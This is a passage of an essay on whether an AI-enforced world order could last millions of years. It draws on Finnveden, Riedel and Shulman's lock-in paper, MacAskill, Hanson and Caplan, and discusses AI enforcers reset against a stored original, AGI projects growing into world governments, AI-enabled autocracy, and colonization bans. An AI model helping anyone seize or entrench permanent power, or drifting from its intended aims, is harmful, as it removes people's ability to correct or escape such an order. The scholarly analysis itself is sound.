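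## 2021 to 2026: A lasting world order and the case against one

A government that limits copying at home has to last as long as anyone wants to break the limit, and so does a singleton, the single world order that Bostrom thought necessary to steer evolution. No state has kept its laws for more than a few thousand years, and if a government fell, the race it had held back could start again.

The longer an order has to last, the smaller its yearly risk of collapse must be. An order with a one in a million chance of collapsing in any year has a 37% chance of lasting a million years and practically no chance of lasting a billion. To have a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, an order needs a yearly risk of about one in ten billion.

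### Keeping a constitution for a million years

Laws change partly because rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and judges reinterpret old texts. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work people can, could overcome all three sources of change. According to the paper, AGI-based institutions could, with high probability, competently pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

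They call a feature of the world locked in once the range of its plausible long-run outcomes has become much narrower. Daily life can still change a great deal. For example, a society could be locked into a cycle of booms and busts.

The founders of such an order would begin by storing their values in digital form, perhaps as an AI trained to understand a long and complex constitution. Computers can compare copies and correct errors, as Shulman had proposed for space probes. Suppose ten copies are in different places, each has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and someone replaces the lost ones every year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10^20, or about one in a hundred billion over a billion years.

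AI systems would then interpret and enforce the constitution. They might run the whole country, or only control the police and the army, settle disputes about what the constitution means, and stop anyone from building disloyal machines. They wouldn't age, so no generation of officials would have to hand power to the next.

But these systems' aims might drift as they kept learning. To prevent this, the enforcers could load the original AI from storage and ask it whether its successors still followed the constitution, then reset any that didn't. The philosopher William MacAskill, who describes the scheme in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares it to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

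Hanson had objected to Shulman's earlier version of this idea, in which regular resets would erase much of what the copies had learned. In the later version, the original can act only as a judge, and successors that pass its test can keep their knowledge. However, an AI from the first year might not understand a dispute from the 900,000th. Someone would have to explain it to the AI, and could mislead it.

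### How such an order could still fail

Finnveden and colleagues argue that this kind of lock-in would be technically feasible, not that anyone will attempt it. It would need the support of most of the world's economic and military power at the start, and the means to defend itself afterwards. The founders would have to know how to give an AI the aims they intended, because the safeguards that preserved those aims would also preserve any mistake in them.

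The ten-copy calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If all ten have the same design flaw, or one war can reach all ten sites, the extra copies add little protection. Backups also would not help against a stronger outside power.

Hanson doubted that agents who live forever would keep the same values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias post replying to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he pointed out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. He added that software doesn't age either, but it also changes and "consistently rots".

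This is a good objection to relying on long life alone, but Finnveden and his colleagues also rely on enforcement and regular comparison with the original. Software often stops working because the machines and programs around it change. MacAskill expects such changes to slow as society approaches "technological maturity", when it has discovered essentially everything it could. An order founded soon after the invention of AGI would still have to survive the rapid change before then.

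### From ten years to forever

A new world government could secure its power in stages, without a million-year plan. In MacAskill's Forethought essay, its leaders first make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk falls. Ten such periods, each twice as long as the last, cover 10,230 years. If the leaders have a 20% chance of losing power in each period, they have an 11% chance of surviving all ten. If the risk instead halves each time, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, their chance is about 65%, however many more periods follow.

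MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may already have done something similar. Their constitution has helped preserve liberal values for over 250 years. If the country leads in building superintelligence and bases AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders will have influenced the distant future in a way they would have liked.

He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Suppose, for example, that the future will be either excellent or worthless, and that the two now seem equally likely. The variance falls by a third if, by 2100, a well-informed observer can give one of them a 79% chance.

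Hanson thought *What We Owe the Future* relied on an implausible event: one AI suddenly improving so much that its owner can take over the world. The 2025 essay describes more gradual routes. A small lead could become decisive if growth keeps accelerating. If star systems are as easy to defend as Hanson expected, their first owners could keep them indefinitely without a world government. Two countries could also bind themselves with something like Bostrom and Shulman's treaty bots, although MacAskill thinks checking the machines would require advances in understanding how AI systems work.

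The founders of a lasting order might not intend to create it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, which MacAskill published with Rose Hadshar in January 2026, considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI grew into a world government. MacAskill and Hadshar tentatively prefer a government-led project to a company-led one, because nobody designed or tested company rules for controlling political power. An AI that obeyed the chief executive would probably make that person an autocrat. If it obeyed the company's rules instead, the chief executive might still outwit the board or win it over.

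### Why a central power might keep everyone at home

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that people will want a strong world government and will then want to stop interstellar colonization to protect it. Human organizations have been growing larger and taking on more tasks for centuries. He thinks that within a few more centuries, a world government might manage economic competition, population growth and changes in values.

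Independent colonies could undo this. They could let their populations explode, abandon the home world's values, and outcompete its industries. They would also lower the status of whoever ran the central government. The authorities would therefore want to control the colonies tightly or forbid them, but control over interstellar distances is very hard. A governor 25 light-years away who asked for instructions would wait 50 years for an answer. One of Hanson's readers wondered why a garrison so far from home would keep obeying orders.

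A single escape could start the race. Suppose each settled star system has a one in a million chance every year that a group escapes and expands without limit. The chance of an escape within a thousand years is then 0.1% with one system and 63% with a thousand. A government that valued its rules highly enough might prefer to ban all but the nearest colonies.

Bostrom had suggested another solution in a note to his 2004 paper. The law could require ever stricter checks on the loyalty of new colonizers as technology improved, so that the chance of a defection fell towards zero. For this to work, the risk from each colony would have to fall faster than the number of colonies rose.

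Overcoming Bias readers disagreed about whether a ban could last. One pointed out that powerful states have sometimes chosen to stop expanding, especially when they felt they had no rivals. Roman emperors feared popular generals, and Ming China gave up its great fleets and moved many communities away from the coast. Another noted that thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea, and asked what kind of tyranny could prevent every escape forever. But escaping Earth would require a starship, which for now would be much harder to hide than a person crossing a border.

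Hanson even suggests that some UFOs might belong to an old civilization that has banned its own expansion and is here to enforce the ban on humanity. His prediction about human governments doesn't depend on this idea.

### A world culture without competitors

Hanson also worries about what would happen to the people who stayed at home. In *Our Big Oops* (Overcoming Bias), he argues that human cultures used to stay adapted to their conditions because there were hundreds of thousands of them and those that went wrong soon died out. When a village's culture led its members into famine or defeat, neighbours replaced it. Those cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, and now largely into one shared by elites across the world. War, famine and disease now kill far fewer cultures, while activists and new technology change customs faster than ever.

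He calls the result cultural drift. Businesses still improve by trial and error, because one firm can try something new without the rest. But norms that everyone has to share, such as those on family size, may get worse for a long time before anything corrects them. Low fertility is his clearest example. If women had 1.5 children on average, rather than the 2.1 needed to keep the population steady, the population would fall to about 3.5% of its size in ten generations.

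Small religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, which have been doubling about every 20 years, might then take over. A group of 400,000 growing at that rate would pass 8 billion in less than 300 years. Hanson expects that their descendants would also become rich and peaceful, and drift.

In *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a critic asked from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem, since people who like the new norms may not care whether those norms are adaptive. Hanson answers that lineages that don't sustain themselves disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist.

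That is true, but it requires only that a culture can keep itself going. Bostrom's eudaemonic agents might lose to faster-growing rivals and still be able to support themselves for a billion years if they had none. Cultural drift would threaten them if it left them with too few people or unable to maintain the machines they depended on.

Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?* warns that global governance may make the whole world system more prone to such decay. In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson says that a world government may promise more than it can deliver, yet preserve itself more easily because it faces no outside threats. It might therefore survive waste that would ruin a state with competitors.

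Making the government more capable would not necessarily help. Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* discusses futarchy, Hanson's proposal that people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. He had suggested that such a government might prevent civilization from collapsing, but later decided he had missed the most worrying case, a competent world government with bad values. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he expects well-run places with harmful goals to decline faster and those with adaptive goals to do better. Selection among them would eventually bring improvement, after a painful transition. A single government with one set of goals would leave no such differences to select from.

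### Tyrants who don't need heirs

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) drew a similar warning from the history of dictatorships. He asked whether the main totalitarian regimes ended quickly by accident or because such regimes can't last. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's.

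In a 2005 summary for Econlib, written before the chapter appeared, Caplan argued that a totalitarian state with freer rivals faces a dilemma. It needs successors who still believe in it, but it must also let them learn from the outside world or it will fall dangerously far behind. What they learn may destroy their belief. A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no outside world to learn from, and a technology that solved the problem of succession would remove the dilemma even sooner.

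Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. In passages he quoted for Econlib (2008), he warned that exaggerated fears of other disasters might become the excuse for creating a world government, and that unification might be a greater threat than the dangers it was meant to prevent. He wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the risk.

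The scheme in *AGI and lock-in* is the sort of technology that Caplan feared. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s and staffed the government, police and army with copies of himself. Later rulers might not need to watch their citizens if they could design them never to want to rebel. MacAskill also warns in his Forethought essay that people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic.

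A Cato Institute essay that supports globalization but opposes world government shares Bostrom's worry that people harmed by a world government's policies would have nowhere to go. One of Caplan's readers replied that a carefully planned democratic world government might be safer than a national one in one respect, because would-be despots usually justify extraordinary powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, and a world government would have none. However, despots have also found plenty of enemies at home. Another reader answered that governments already ignore written limits on their power and would do so more readily if nobody could leave.

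### Few rules, or rules that can change

Bostrom replies to such fears that a singleton needn't be a state and could be just a shared moral code or a machine that enforces a few rules. He also warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and wasteful as a large bureaucracy.

A shared moral code would not create a central position of power for a dictator to seize. It could still be oppressive, as Alexander's country of electric shocks shows, and it might not stop a rebel who was willing to live without other people's approval.

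A singleton with few rules could still need great power. Suppose its only law forbids launching self-reproducing probes. To enforce it, the singleton would have to know what every factory and laboratory can build and be able to stop any of them. Bostrom says that a singleton could permit novelty and experiment because it could always intervene later if something went wrong. But whoever controlled that ability could also use it for other purposes, and the surveillance and mind control that he thinks might make a singleton stable would also be useful to a tyrant.

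A narrow singleton could reduce cultural drift by protecting many separate societies from conquest. It would then have to decide whether to let them fail. Harmful customs could persist if it rescued every society in trouble, but without any rescues, societies would again be under pressure to give up whatever didn't help them survive. It might protect a failing society from conquest while letting people leave, but then the societies would compete for members.

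MacAskill would rather delay any permanent choice of values. In passages that Hanson quotes from *What We Owe the Future*, he proposes a "long reflection", perhaps lasting many centuries, in which people are safe from disaster and can debate what a good life is before they settle the stars. He admits that this is paradoxical, because people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

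In Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that a power strong enough to hold back competition for so long might itself freeze values, and that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk. Hanson expects values to converge much faster under central regulation than under competition. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far.

One solution would be a constitution that people can amend, with AI systems that enforce the amendment procedure as strictly as everything else. A government that could design its citizens could design them to vote as it wished, so the constitution would have to forbid that. A right to amend also allows selection to resume. Suppose that a tenth of the voters want to abolish the limits on growth, and their numbers grow by 5% a year while everyone else's grow by 4%. After about 300 years they would have a two-thirds majority. The constitution could prevent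 this by limiting how fast any group may multiply or how many votes its new members receive, but only if the majority could not repeal that rule.

### When a restrained civilization meets an unrestrained one

Even a perfect ban would bind only the civilization that adopted it. Hanson uses the term "grabby" for civilizations that expand aggressively and fill space with their descendants. He argues that we would meet one in roughly a billion years, based on how early humanity appeared in the history of the universe and three other facts. A civilization that had forbidden its own expansion would then be at a great disadvantage. But Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that a danger so remote may matter little to a government compared with its immediate worries.

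Something similar happened to Ming China over a much shorter time. Its last great voyage ended in 1433, and Portuguese ships reached its coast about 80 years later.

A long reflection would lose little territory to distant aliens, provided that it eventually ended, while a permanent ban would lose much more. Suppose a rival two billion light-years away starts spreading now at nearly the speed of light. If humanity does the same, and we ignore the expansion of the universe, the two meet halfway. If humanity waits a million years, they meet 0.05% closer to Earth, and if it waits 100 million years, 5% closer. If humanity never leaves, the rival can take everything up to the edge of the solar system.

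A singleton could also expand at almost full speed and meet the rival with comparable resources, if it could ensure that its colonies remained loyal. If it stayed at home, it might survive by being too difficult to conquer. One Overcoming Bias reader compared such a civilization to Afghanistan, which larger powers have repeatedly invaded and left. The difficulty of conquest might deter a rival who wanted a profit, but not one of Carlsmith's locusts, who might have far more resources by then.

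All of this depends on how common other civilizations are. Carlsmith guessed that they are too rare to matter, but MacAskill thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if all life on Earth died out. If nobody else is within reach, a ban leaves distant galaxies empty but doesn't expose anyone to attack.

If others are within reach, the loss depends on what they would do with the territory. MacAskill makes this point in his Forethought essay about human extinction, which may affect who fills our part of space more than whether anyone does. Someone with no idea whether aliens would be better or worse than humans might not mind leaving the galaxies to them. Olson finds that fast strategies tend to dominate, which suggests that any neighbours we met would be good at expanding. They could still resemble either Shulman's Locusts or his Eudaimonians,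 since the Eudaimonians expand almost as fast.

### Too much control or too little

Whether to risk a lasting world order depends on how much value competition would leave, how likely the order is to be good, and how bad a bad one would be. The table shows how likely a good order must be for the attempt to be worthwhile on average, assuming that a good order would secure everything worth having.

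| Share of value left by competition | If a bad order is worth nothing | If a bad order is as bad as a good one is good |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% |

Shulman's even split between Eudaimonians and Locusts matches the middle row, and Greenblatt's rough estimate that defenders would save 80% of the future's value matches the bottom row. Someone who accepts either should want strong evidence that the order would be good. Alexander, who expected competition to leave almost nothing of value, could reasonably accept a gardener with a much smaller chance of being good, unless a bad gardener might create something worse than an empty universe.

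The calculation leaves out the vast suffering that unrestrained competitors might create. If they did create it, the numbers in the left-hand column should be lower or even negative. On the other hand, the risk of tyranny and stagnation under top-down limits, which Carlsmith fears, weakens the case for attempting a good order because it lowers the chance of success.

People who wait to create an order can learn more about what it should do and avoid making an early mistake permanent. But if they wait too long, the first colonists may be out of reach, or competition may have changed what people want. Even a ban on leaving that was set to expire after a thousand years would be temporary only if its enforcers gave up power at the end. They might instead spend that time extending their rule, like the leaders MacAskill describes, who use each period in office to secure a longer one.
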